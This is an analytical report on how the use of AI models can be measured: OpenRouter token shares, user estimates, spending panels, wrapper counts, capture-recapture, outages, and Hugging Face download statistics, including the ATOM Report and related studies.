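*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter has just under 1% of the market for running language models. A rough calculation gives a similar share. OpenRouter handled about 100 trillion tokens in 2025, which would have cost $100 million at $1 per million tokens. Menlo Ventures, as cited by Demirer and colleagues, estimated that businesses were spending $8.4 billion on model APIs by the middle of that year. If that is a yearly rate, OpenRouter's share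 was about 1.2%.

OpenRouter has since grown much larger. It handled 115 trillion tokens in the first week of September 2026, up from 4.9 trillion a year earlier, and at that pace it would handle 6 quadrillion in a year. excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript* (2026) of an interview with the analyst Azeem Azhar gives the closest thing to a current total for the market, an estimate of $175 billion a year for all AI spending, based on June 2026.

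| Average price per million tokens | OpenRouter's yearly total | Share of all AI spending ($175 billion) | Share if a third of that is API spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $6.0 billion | 3.4% | 10% |
| $0.30 | $1.8 billion | 1.0% | 3% |

The $1 is close to what OpenRouter's customers paid for the text they sent in 2025. The average is probably lower now because so much traffic goes to free and cheap models. The last column is needed because the $175 billion includes consumer subscriptions and the computing that developers buy for training. The one-third is a guess. So OpenRouter's share of the API market has probably grown, but it is likely to be below 10%.

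Even a 1% sample of the market would give very accurate rankings if it were random, but OpenRouter's customers choose it because they want to switch models easily, compare new ones or use free ones. A company that has settled on one model and runs a lot of traffic through it can avoid OpenRouter's fee by buying directly. OpenRouter's data are therefore likely to exaggerate how quickly people change models, and to understate the use of models that companies buy in bulk from the developer or a cloud host. Programming made up nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025 and roleplay about 15%, a mix that is unlikely to match the economy as a whole.

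OpenRouter no longer accounts for all use through aggregators either. In 2025, Demirer and colleagues knew of no other aggregator with substantial use by businesses, but *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a growing number of competitors.

OpenRouter's count is safest to use as a minimum. If it shows two trillion tokens a week for a model, at least that much use reached the model through an intermediary. The right multiplier for estimating total use could be 5 for a free Chinese model and 500 for an OpenAI model, so it would be a mistake to multiply by 100 just because OpenRouter has about 1% of the market.

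### From tokens to users

A person chatting with a model might send 100 messages a week. If the model processes 2,000 tokens per message, including the earlier conversation it has to reprocess, that person uses 200,000 tokens a week.

A coding agent, which writes and tests software by calling a model repeatedly, uses far more tokens. If it makes 100 calls an hour and sends 50,000 tokens of code and instructions each time, it uses 5 million tokens an hour, as many as the chat user uses in almost six months. A programmer who runs the agent for ten hours a week would use 50 million tokens a week.

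In early September 2026 OpenRouter's home page showed 2.0 trillion weekly tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of people behind them depends on how the tokens divide between chat and agents:

| Share of tokens from coding agents | Chat users | Agent users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 million | 0 | 10 million |
| 50% | 5 million | 20,000 | 5.02 million |
| 90% | 1 million | 36,000 | 1.04 million |
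| 100% | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The highest total is 250 times the lowest. In the middle rows, nearly all the people are chat users, even when agents use 90% of the tokens. An estimate of reach therefore depends mostly on the amount of chat traffic, which may be a small share of tokens that nobody has measured well. Both usage levels are invented, and if the typical chat user sends 20 messages a week instead of 100, every figure in the chat column is five times as high.

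Token counts can grow much faster than user numbers, as they did at OpenRouter. In May 2026, OpenRouter (2026) announced 100 trillion tokens a month and more than 8 million users. By early September, it claimed on its home page to have over 300 trillion tokens a month and more than 10 million users, so tokens had tripled while users had grown by about a quarter. 一色 suspects that the growth comes from programs calling models repeatedly, such as his own, which translates the titles of research papers every day without him touching it.

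Dividing 300 trillion tokens by 10 million users gives an average of 30 million tokens per user a month, and at that rate GPT-5.6 Sol would have about 290,000 users on OpenRouter. This estimate assumes that Sol's users resemble the average, which a few very heavy accounts could dominate, so it may be no more reliable than the table even though both inputs are published. The user count is also uncertain, because the same home page lists 4.2 million users for the apps on OpenRouter without explaining how that figure relates to the 10 million.

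The number of requests on each model's page can narrow the range. If a model averages 1,500 tokens per request, much of its traffic could be chat. If it averages 40,000, agents or programs that process long documents probably use most of the tokens.

### Business spending panels and surveys

Payments provide another view of the market. Ramp, an American company that supplies corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, tracks how many of its customers pay each AI company in a given month. Menlo Ventures surveys people who buy AI for large companies and estimates how much money goes to each developer.

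Customer counts and spending can rank the same companies in opposite orders. Suppose 40 firms each pay OpenAI $500 a month for chat subscriptions, and 10 firms each pay Anthropic $20,000 a month for its API. OpenAI has four times as many customers, but Anthropic receives ten times as much money, $200,000 against $20,000. Counting the employees who use each company's models could put OpenAI ahead again.

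Payment records can miss downstream exposure because they normally identify only the company that received the money. If a firm buys Claude through Amazon, the payment goes to Amazon, together with what the firm owes for storage and servers. Almost half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud companies, and a panel like Ramp's could miss them all. A subscription to Cursor likewise appears as a payment to Cursor, whichever model the programmers use. Ramp's customers are also unlikely to be typical of businesses in general, especially those outside the United States.

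A survey can measure cloud purchases better, since the person answering may well know that her company runs Claude on Amazon. She is less likely to know which model is inside the contract-drafting app that the legal department bought. The results also depend on whom the survey firm asks and how it converts their answers into dollars. Menlo Ventures invests in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has a financial interest in the results. Its figures may still be right, but that interest is a reason to look for the same result in a source without a stake.

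The payment panels are more useful for measuring the size of the intermediaries. If the number of firms paying for Cursor doubles in a year, that channel has probably grown a lot, though researchers would still need to find out which models its users choose.

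## Can wrappers be counted from outside?

An outsider can count wrappers only roughly. OpenRouter's pages list the apps that buy through it and identify themselves. Finding the rest means looking for other traces, such as a model's name in public code or its developer's name in a privacy document. Each kind of trace misses many wrappers and usually picks up some products that don't use the model. Only app stores give much idea of how many people use each product.

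### Public code

A program that calls a model usually has to name it, so if the code is public, a text search can find the name. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the exact names of 16,977 models from Hugging Face. A security scanner had flagged every one, for example because loading the model's file could run hidden code. The search found 3,757 of the models (22%) in at least one project, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 projects.

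Many of these mentions have little to do with use. The most mentioned model, which appeared 976 times in 350 projects, was one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. To study how programs load the models, Nguyen and colleagues kept only Python files that weren't tests, which left 817 of the 5,040 projects. Some of the others may well use a model from another programming language, so the share with real use is probably higher than one in six. But it's uncertain whether even the 817 all use a model, because the researchers analysed the code without running it.

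The search also missed programs that assemble a model's name as they run. Nguyen and colleagues consider their totals a likely lower bound, which seems right for the number of projects that contain a flagged model, since so much code is private. But some of the projects they found may be abandoned experiments that nobody uses.

The 22% can't be applied to other models because models that fail a security scan aren't typical. An outsider could run the same search for the names of Claude or GPT models, but it would probably turn up mostly tutorials, student projects and open-source tools. Companies that sell wrappers rarely publish their server code.

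### Apps that name their models

Hugging Face also hosts small applications, and their pages can list the models they use. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,859 of these applications and found a list of models for 2,008 (52%). Even on a site built for sharing models, they couldn't link the remaining 48% to a model this way.

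The 2,008 applications named 2,975 models, 2,059 of which appeared in only one application. The image generator FLUX.1-dev appeared in 64. Most of the 36 categories in the sample have about 130 applications each, probably because of how the site lists them, so these counts can't show which kinds of application are most common in the wider economy.

The number of applications is also a poor guide to the number of users. HuggingChat, Hugging Face's own chatbot, counts as one application, and so does a student's demo. Ma and colleagues measured popularity by visitors' "likes" and found that nearly two-thirds of the applications had 50 or fewer, while only 64 had more than 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues found their flagged models in 1,239 Hugging Face applications, which averaged about nine likes each. Most people who use an application never like it, so likes can't be converted into a number of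 users, but they suggest that a few applications have most of the users.

### Package dependencies

Programmers usually call a model through a package, a ready-made piece of code from the developer. A separate file lists the packages a program needs. Ma and colleagues found these files much easier to work with than information about models. The applications named 6,089 versions of packages directly, and those required another 2,773.

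Counting the projects that install OpenAI's package still has three problems as a way to count OpenAI wrappers. First, the package works with every model OpenAI sells through its API, so installing it doesn't show which model a project uses. Second, companies such as DeepSeek also accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a program can use the package without contacting OpenAI. Third, a project may install the package only because another package requires it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems. The projects named 4,664 direct dependencies, but installing everything they needed brought in 11,508 packages. Counting only projects that name OpenAI's package themselves is therefore safer.

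Packages can sometimes show what private software does, because anyone who downloads a phone app can inspect the packages inside it. This works only if the app calls the model from the phone. Most wrapper developers have good reason to route requests through their own server, since an API key stored in the app would be easy to steal. The model developer's package is then on the server, where outsiders can't see it.

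### App stores and subprocessor lists

Most attempts to identify the model from an app's network traffic fail because of the same relay through the wrapper's server. Someone monitoring the traffic sees only that server's address. Cursor was an exception because it left the name of its Kimi-based model in the data it sent.

App-store listings are easier to search. An outsider can collect every app whose name or description includes "GPT" or "Claude", but this finds apps that advertise a model, not necessarily apps that use it. A developer may keep the supplier secret, or put "GPT" in an app's name to attract customers while running a cheaper model. Google's store shows a range for the number of installations, which is closer to a user count than any other trace. However, "1M+" can mean anything from one to five million, and many people install an app and never open it again. Browser-based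 products and assistants inside office software may have no listing.

For business software, the best trace is probably the vendor's list of subprocessors, the other companies to which it passes personal data it handles for customers. EU data-protection law requires the vendor to get its customers' authorisation before passing on this data, so many vendors publish the list and update it when they add a company. If the contract-drafting app sends lawyers' questions to OpenAI, its list should include OpenAI, even though its code is private. Vendors also have a legal reason to keep the list accurate, and old copies can show roughly when a vendor took on a new supplier.

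Subprocessor lists name companies rather than models. If an app buys Claude through Amazon, its list may show only Amazon Web Services, which would also appear if Amazon just hosted the app's website. A count of lists that name Anthropic could miss much of the Claude use that goes through cloud companies. An app that lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might send nearly everything to one of them and keep the others as backups. Consumer apps often don't publish a list.

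### Servers visible in internet scans

Outsiders can detect some of the open-weight models that people run themselves. Ollama, a popular program for running them, accepts requests on a standard network port and lists its installed models for any program that queries it. Scanning services such as Shodan and Censys regularly probe addresses across the internet, so they can find open Ollama servers and record their models.

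By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. A scan therefore finds servers whose owners have opened them to the internet, sometimes by mistake, and misses those behind a company firewall. The servers it misses include most of the private deployments that a download count can't measure either. Closed models don't appear in these scans.

Scans can also overcount. They may include decoy servers that security researchers set up to attract attackers, and they may count a home computer several times in a month if its address changes every few days. Even a perfect count of servers would not measure use, because a model that someone installed and forgot would look the same as one that serves a thousand employees.

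### How far mentions overstate use

The best evidence on the gap between mentions and use comes from science. *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that counting citations overstated the use of foundation models (large pretrained models adaptable to many tasks) by 141% over five years. For every 100 papers that used a model, about 241 cited one, so about 41% of the citing papers had used what they cited.

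Trišović and colleagues collected 268,694 papers that cite foundation models and extracted 736,161 citations, each with three sentences of context. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the citations into three categories: background, use of the model as it was, and further training of the model. They counted a paper as using a model if at least one citation described use or further training.

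This rule inflates the count, because a single mistake is enough to misclassify a paper. Trišović and colleagues labelled samples by hand and found that GPT-4.1-mini misclassified about 4.6% of background citations as use or further training. If the mistakes are independent, a paper with ten background citations has a 38% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.954¹⁰). The researchers hand-checked papers in which GPT-4.1-mini had labelled exactly one citation as use or further training. They worked out how often that label was wrong in papers with few or many citations, and reduced their totals to match. Without the correction, they would have overstated use by 15% and further training by 86%.

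The study counts use as "true use" only if a paper describes it next to a citation. It misses cases where a paper cites a model in its introduction and describes using it later without another citation, and cases where scientists use a model and never cite it. Both omissions make true use look too low, and Trišović and colleagues deliberately chose a correction that would err in the same direction. The real overstatement is therefore probably somewhat smaller than 141%, though still large.

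Dividing mentions in code or app stores by 2.41 would be a mistake, because people mention models there for different reasons. Famous models probably also get more mentions from people who don't use them, so the ratio would differ between models. Suppose 1,000 projects mention a famous model and 20% of them use it, while 400 mention a lesser-known model and 75% of them use it. The famous model would have 2.5 times as many mentions, but fewer projects would use it (200 against 300).

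A better approach is to copy the method and check a sample by hand. If 1,000 projects mention a model and a random sample of 100 includes 40 that actually call it, the best estimate is 400 projects, with a 95% range of about 300 to 500. This would take a day or two for most lists of wrappers. It corrects the count for false entries but not for wrappers that the search missed.

### Estimating the wrappers nobody has found

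Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method is called capture-recapture, and it also works with two lists of wrappers:

**estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) ÷ number of wrappers on both lists**

Suppose list A has 400 wrappers of a model and list B has 300, with 60 on both, so list A includes 20% of list B. If list A also includes 20% of all wrappers, the total is 400 ÷ 0.2 = 2,000, the same as the formula gives (400 × 300 ÷ 60). The two lists together contain 640 different wrappers, so about 1,360 are on neither. Because the overlap is small, the 95% range for the total is roughly 1,600 to 2,400 from chance alone.

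The formula assumes that being on one list makes a wrapper no more likely to be on the other. This is rarely true, because well-known products tend to get onto every list. Here is what happens if there really are 2,000 wrappers, of which 200 are well known:

| | Wrappers that exist | On list A | On list B | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 200 | 160 | 140 | 112 |
| Obscure | 1,800 | 240 | 160 | 21 |
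| Total | 2,000 | 400 | 300 | 133 |

The lists are as long as before, but the overlap has risen from 60 to 133, so the formula gives only about 900. The lists are nearly complete only for famous products, but the large overlap makes them look nearly complete for all products. Estimating the two groups separately fixes this, giving 160 × 140 ÷ 112 = 200 famous products and about 1,800 obscure wrappers. In practice, a researcher would have to sort the products by something like their number of reviews, which would remove only part of the error.

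Other problems make the estimate too high. Subprocessor lists mostly cover business software and app stores mostly cover consumer products, so the two may overlap very little. With only 10 wrappers in common, the formula would give 12,000. The estimate also rises if one list uses company names, the other uses product names, and the researcher fails to match them. Missing 15 of the 60 matches raises it from 2,000 to about 2,700.

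False entries can also inflate the estimate. If half the products on list A only mention the model without using it, and none of those are on list B, the correct calculation is 200 × 300 ÷ 60, and the total falls to 1,000. Both lists therefore need hand-checking first. Even then, the estimate covers only wrappers that could have appeared on a list, so it leaves out a bank's internal assistant with no public trace.

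The result is also a count of products rather than users, and the missing products may have few users. If the 200 well-known wrappers average 100,000 users and the 1,800 obscure ones average 500, the obscure ones have 0.9 million of the 20.9 million users, or about 4%, ignoring people who use more than one. If the obscure ones average 5,000, they have almost a third. Finding the served share of the biggest wrappers would usually improve an estimate of reach more than a better count of the small ones, unless there is evidence that the small ones have many users.

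### What outages and cut-offs reveal

When a model suddenly becomes unavailable, products that depend on it may fail or change. Suppose a researcher sends a test question to 500 apps every few minutes, and 10 normally don't respond. If 90 don't respond during an hour when one developer's API is down, about 80 of them probably depended on that developer and had no working backup.

This test doesn't require cooperation from the apps' owners, but it misses apps that switch automatically to another model. Large wrappers can best afford a backup, so the test may miss the products with the most users. An outsider might still detect a switch by fingerprinting the app's responses. The test can also point to the wrong company, because a failure at Amazon can take down apps that it hosts, whichever model they use. Comparing several outages at different companies would help separate model failures from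 hosting failures.

A cut-off can reveal more than an outage because people can't just wait an hour for the model to return. AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes two cases from 2025. In June, Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, it revoked OpenAI's own access after finding that OpenAI staff had used Claude for internal comparisons. The more programmers left Windsurf after the restriction instead of picking another model there, the more Windsurf would have seemed to depend on Claude. Measuring this would require user numbers from before and after the restriction.

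OpenAI's abandoned plan to stop supplying Cursor would have been a larger test. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August 2026, which it said gave the longest notice the contract allowed. According to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, OpenAI extended access on that day without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that covers its GPT-6 models.

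Even if OpenAI had gone ahead, the results would have been hard to interpret. Programmers had eleven weeks to change models, so some would have switched long before 12 November, and comparing that day with the day before would have missed them. Traffic on Cursor's contract could also have fallen to zero while many of those programmers kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys or through a cloud company.

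The notice prompted Truell to disclose OpenAI's 5% share of Cursor's traffic, and it may also have created a small natural experiment. In August OpenAI said it would not give Cursor any new models, so a fall in OpenAI's share by November could indicate how many programmers had moved to newer models from other companies. But Engadget reported that Anthropic had promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, which could also have drawn people away from OpenAI. Separating the two effects would require Cursor's weekly traffic figures for each model.

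## What do downloads of open-weight models measure?

Outages and cut-offs reveal little about open-weight models, because people who have the weights can keep running them whatever the developer does. The main public evidence about these copies is the download counter on each model's Hugging Face page. It counts requests for particular files, and this count can differ greatly from the number of people who use the model. Two of the most thorough studies of downloads differ on whether DeepSeek or Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, is ahead.

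### What Hugging Face counts

Hugging Face counts only requests for certain "query files" as downloads, according to its *Models Download Stats*. A large model's weights may fill a hundred files, so counting every file would count one download as a hundred. The default query file is config.json, a short file that describes how the model is built, though developers of software for running models can choose a different one.

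Hugging Face counts as downloads both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only details such as its size. A program that already has the model can therefore add a download every time it starts, just by checking whether its copy is up to date.

This helps to explain some very high counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives 10.4 million downloads for Kimi K2.5, the model behind Cursor's Composer 2, in its first 90 days. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and takes up roughly 500 gigabytes even at low precision, so 10.4 million complete copies would total about 5 billion gigabytes. Few people own a computer that can run it. Most of the requests probably came from servers and automated programs, and many may have fetched only config.json.

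The rule is different for GGUF, a file format popular for running quantized models on ordinary computers. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file, so someone who downloads a whole repository with ten versions of a model adds ten downloads. Hugging Face notes that most people download only one file.

The counter can also miss real downloads. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a model's count can stay at zero if its page has no recognised query file, or if people fetch the weights with code that skips that file.

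Hugging Face tells publishers that its download figures aren't deduplicated by user. For datasets, though, it counts everything that one IP address downloads from the same dataset within five minutes as one download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Publishers on its Enterprise Plus plan can pay extra for anonymised logs of requests for their own models and use them to count unique downloaders, but outsiders can't get these logs.

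Even a model's all-time download total can go down. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a programmer who recorded the totals each day showed that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 6.69 million to 6.00 million between 8 and 13 June 2026. A Hugging Face employee replied that the team knew about the issue and was working on it. Researchers often estimate daily downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next day's, so they need to watch for such drops.

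### A test program and a company

Suppose a developer tests some software automatically 20 times a day, each time on a fresh machine that downloads a small model. Meanwhile, a company downloads another model once and builds it into an app with a million users.

| | Public downloads in 30 days | Downloads without same-day repeats | People who use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test program | 600 | 30 | 0 |
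| Company's app | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Removing repeat downloads corrects most of the first error but not the second. It may not help much with the first either if the fresh machines look like different users.

For example, the developers of vLLM, software for running models on servers, test it automatically with OPT-125M, a small model that has very little real use (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*).

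The two errors don't cancel out, because they tend to affect different models. Developers like to test with small models because they load quickly. Very large models mostly reach people through companies that host them, and a host's downloads depend more on how it sets up its servers than on how many customers it has. A host with 500 servers may add one download in total if it keeps an internal copy, but about 2,100 a month if each server fetches the model again once a week.

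### Copies from other places

People also get models from sites that Hugging Face's counter doesn't cover. Alibaba runs ModelScope, a similar site used mainly in China, and Ollama downloads models from its own library by default. A mirror, a site that offers copies of another site's files, may download a model once and supply it to thousands of people. The sites' counts could be added together only if they all defined a download the same way, and even then, anyone who used two sites would be counted twice.

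Copies on Hugging Face itself are a bigger problem for smaller models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report that Hugging Face published in August, counts 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself published only 54. Each conversion's page has its own download counter. Longpre and colleagues found that a single republisher, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, more than any developer of original models. Crediting those downloads to the original developers requires tracing every copy to its source.

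### The ATOM Report

Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand of Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They exclude image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. Their report grew out of the ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for more investment in American open models.

By March 2026 these models had 2.04 billion downloads, six times the 339 million they had a year earlier. Chinese models had 1.15 billion, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Lambert and Brand also give a total of "over 3 billion" for the same period without explaining the difference, which may come from their filtering.

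Some researchers filter out days with abnormally high downloads. In its usual form, the rule they describe would start with the range that contains the middle half of a model's daily counts, and exclude any day that exceeds the top of that range by more than 2.5 times its width. If the middle half runs from 8,000 to 12,000, the limit is 12,000 + 2.5 × 4,000 = 22,000. This would catch a sudden burst of 200,000 downloads, but not test programs that add 9,000 every day, because steady traffic is part of the normal range.

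Lambert and Brand applied the filter only to data up to 10 July 2025 and have added unfiltered counts since August, so the change of method may account for some of the sixfold growth. About two-thirds of Qwen's 942 million downloads date from the unfiltered months. China overtook the United States in late July 2025, but the exact date is uncertain because it falls within weeks of the change. China's lead is probably real, since it had grown to 428 million downloads by March 2026 and Chinese models had 72.7% of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data for January 2026.

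Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads. Those with 7 to 9 billion account for 33.8%, more than any other size class. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The 2.04 billion downloads are therefore mostly requests for models far below the frontier. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads.

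MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model that Xiaomi released in December 2025, is the clearest case of downloads failing to measure use. It went from nothing to 27.2% of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's ten most used open models in January 2026, without a matching rise in downloads. A few hosts can serve a huge number of requests from a few copies. The model's share of all open-model tokens was somewhat lower, and OpenRouter's customers are known for rushing to new models, but downloads still reflected very little of its growth there.

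Meta's Llama models, by contrast, fell from 37.4% of those tokens in January 2025 to zero by August. They were still second in total downloads in March 2026, with 476 million, because all-time totals include downloads from when the models were more popular.

Lambert and Brand nevertheless conclude that downloads correlate strongly with all the other usage data they have. Their conclusion seems fair for the broad shift from American to Chinese models, but applying it to a particular model would be risky.

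### The Relative Adoption Metric

Small models get so many more downloads than large ones that a raw ranking mostly sorts models by size. Older models have also had longer to accumulate downloads. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) corrects for both:

**RAM = a model's downloads at a given age ÷ the tenth-highest downloads in its size class at the same age**

The calculation uses the tenth-highest download count in each of seven model size classes, at seven ages from 7 days to a year after release. It uses this count instead of the average because one very popular small model can raise the average about tenfold relative to the median.

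Qwen3.5-4B, for example, has 4 billion parameters, which puts it in the 1 to 5 billion class. It had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-highest count in its class at that age was 500,000, so its RAM was 2.4 million ÷ 500,000 = 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had only slightly more downloads after 30 days, 2.7 million, but its RAM was 13.09 because the tenth-highest count in its class was only about 206,000.

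A high RAM shows that a model is popular for its size and age, which helps identify models worth studying further. It can't show how many people use the model. Kimi K2.5's RAM rose from 1.64 after a week to 9.55 after 90 days, but Cursor's programmers contributed almost nothing to those figures, because they use Kimi's weights through Composer 2 and never download them.

Any errors in the download counts also affect RAM. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, which gives it a RAM of 0.59. But in Lambert and Brand's list of the most downloaded models, it has 16 million on 23 May 2026, when it was less than 180 days old. Either its total grew about 25-fold in under three months or one of the figures is wrong, and Lambert and Brand don't explain the difference.

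RAM scores from different quarters aren't comparable either, because Lambert and Brand update the reference counts every three months. A week after its release on 4 September 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had about 410,000 downloads and a RAM of 3.39, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. Its predecessor GLM-5 had fewer downloads at the same age, 362,000, but a higher RAM, 5.93. If both models are in the largest size class, the reference count (the tenth-highest) must have roughly doubled, from about 61,000 to 121,000.

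### A stricter count

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and removed models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. They counted 2.2 billion downloads over the five years.

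For most of their rankings they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps loading old models that hardly anyone uses. This is a sensible way to exclude models like OPT-125M, but it also excludes downloads by real users. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, so it disappeared from these rankings a year later. In May 2026 one version of it was still the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion parameters on Lambert and Brand's list, with 152 million downloads. Test programs probably made some of those downloads, but it's hard to believe that they made all of them.

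They mainly study how concentrated the downloads are, which they measure with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares. If four developers have 25% each, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is 0.52.

The researchers found that the concentration of downloads among developers fell for several years and then began to rise. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, thousands of hobbyists and online groups published their own versions, and the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 grew from 20% to more than half. Concentration rose again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen took 14% of recent downloads.

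Longpre and colleagues also examined in more detail the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks. Together, these models had 49.6% of all downloads. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) apparently misreads the paper and gives the same percentage for just 200 models, which makes downloads look much more concentrated than they are.

### How the count changes the ranking

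The size of China's lead over the United States in downloads depends heavily on how downloads are counted. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* covers the same study as the paper but gives much higher shares for both countries. Its figures apparently come from the study's public dashboard, which uses Hugging Face's public counts and so includes repeat downloads.

| Count | Models | China | United States |
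|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, one download per user per day | Created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder | Popular new models | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Lambert and Brand, partly filtered | About 1,500 language models, total to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

The Decoder's figures imply a total of about 6.1 billion downloads for popular new models alone, almost three times what Longpre and colleagues counted for nearly all models over five years. Repeat downloads therefore probably make up most of the public count. These numbers seem inconsistent with Longpre and colleagues' statement that the dashboard's results differ only "slightly" from theirs.

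Repeats may not be the only reason for the gap. In the stricter count, individual users and online groups account for 57.6% of downloads, and many of them republish or adapt other developers' models. If the dashboard credits some of those copies to the original developer, China's share would rise without any change in how people use the models. Longpre and colleagues credit the original developer in some of their charts, and consider it valid to count downloads with or without this adjustment.

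The order of the developers also differs between the counts. In the stricter count, DeepSeek's own pages have 9.6% of downloads of recent models and Qwen's have 4.6%. In Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen had 325 million downloads by September 2025, while DeepSeek had 128 million by January 2026. Qwen publishes many small models that suit automated tests, and DeepSeek is best known for a few very large ones, so removing repeat downloads should raise DeepSeek's share relative to Qwen's. The different periods and selections of models must also contribute to the change in order.

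For small models that people run themselves, the stricter count is the better guide because it removes most of the automated traffic. For a frontier model that few people can run at home, both download counts miss most of the users, and token counts from hosts are more informative. Longpre and colleagues disagree. They concluded that OpenRouter's users and models are too unusual, and that cleaned-up downloads are "by far the most reliable metric" of adoption. They are right that OpenRouter is biased, but its record of MiMo-V2-Flash's use is still better than a download count that captures very little of it.

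### Newer figures

Companies can choose whichever count suits them. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that its open-weight models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, the month that Qwen3.5 came out. At that rate, six months would total about 0.9 billion. Qwen downloads may have grown quickly since then, or Alibaba may have counted downloads from ModelScope, copies by other publishers, or types of model that Lambert and Brand leave out. The article compares the 3 billion with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026, but those two figures come from Hugging Face, so they may not be comparable with Alibaba's.

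Hugging Face's August 2026 report covers every kind of model, so its results differ greatly from Lambert and Brand's. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article about the report, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. The AI Wire adds that one small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, three-quarters of the total that Lambert and Brand counted for their 1,500 models over more than two years. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded.

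The August report also shows that 85.6% of the site's 2.96 million models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more. A year earlier, Longpre and colleagues had found 851,000, even though their count was stricter. A model's lifetime downloads shouldn't fall, so unless publishers removed hundreds of thousands of models, the two counts must define something differently. This is another reason not to build a trend from figures in different reports.

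Interconnects' daily dashboard, launched in 2026, is probably the best source for a consistent trend in downloads. It breaks them down by country and organisation. According to *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*, the Artifacts Hub shows a model's downloads next to its OpenRouter tokens, so anyone can look for other cases like Xiaomi's.

All of this depends on access to Hugging Face's data, and Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the company. There is no public sign so far that the purchase has changed what outsiders can see. Hugging Face was still publishing its regular reviews on 30 November, when the autumn edition of *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* came out (Reynolds et al., 2026).

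The purchase creates a conflict of interest, because Nvidia publishes open-weight models that compete in these rankings. The conflict matters more for Hugging Face's private records than for its public download counts. Lambert and Brand got their figures for 2023 to mid-2025 directly from Hugging Face, and Longpre and colleagues could remove repeat downloads only because they had its internal logs. If Nvidia stopped sharing such data, outsiders could still collect the public totals every day, but they could not tell whether a thousand downloads came from a thousand people or from one test program that ran a thousand times.

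## How are fine-tuned models traced to their base model?

Hugging Face counts downloads separately for each model page, so counting a fine-tuned copy's downloads toward its base model requires a record linking the two. This record is usually a tag on the copy's page. For example, "base_model:finetune:" followed by the name of a Qwen model marks the copy as a fine-tune of that model. Researchers can follow these tags from each copy to its base and build a family tree with the original model at the root. The tree leaves out derivatives that were never uploaded or have no tag.

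### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) builds trees from the metadata of 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models in five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct children, of which 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have derivatives of their own.

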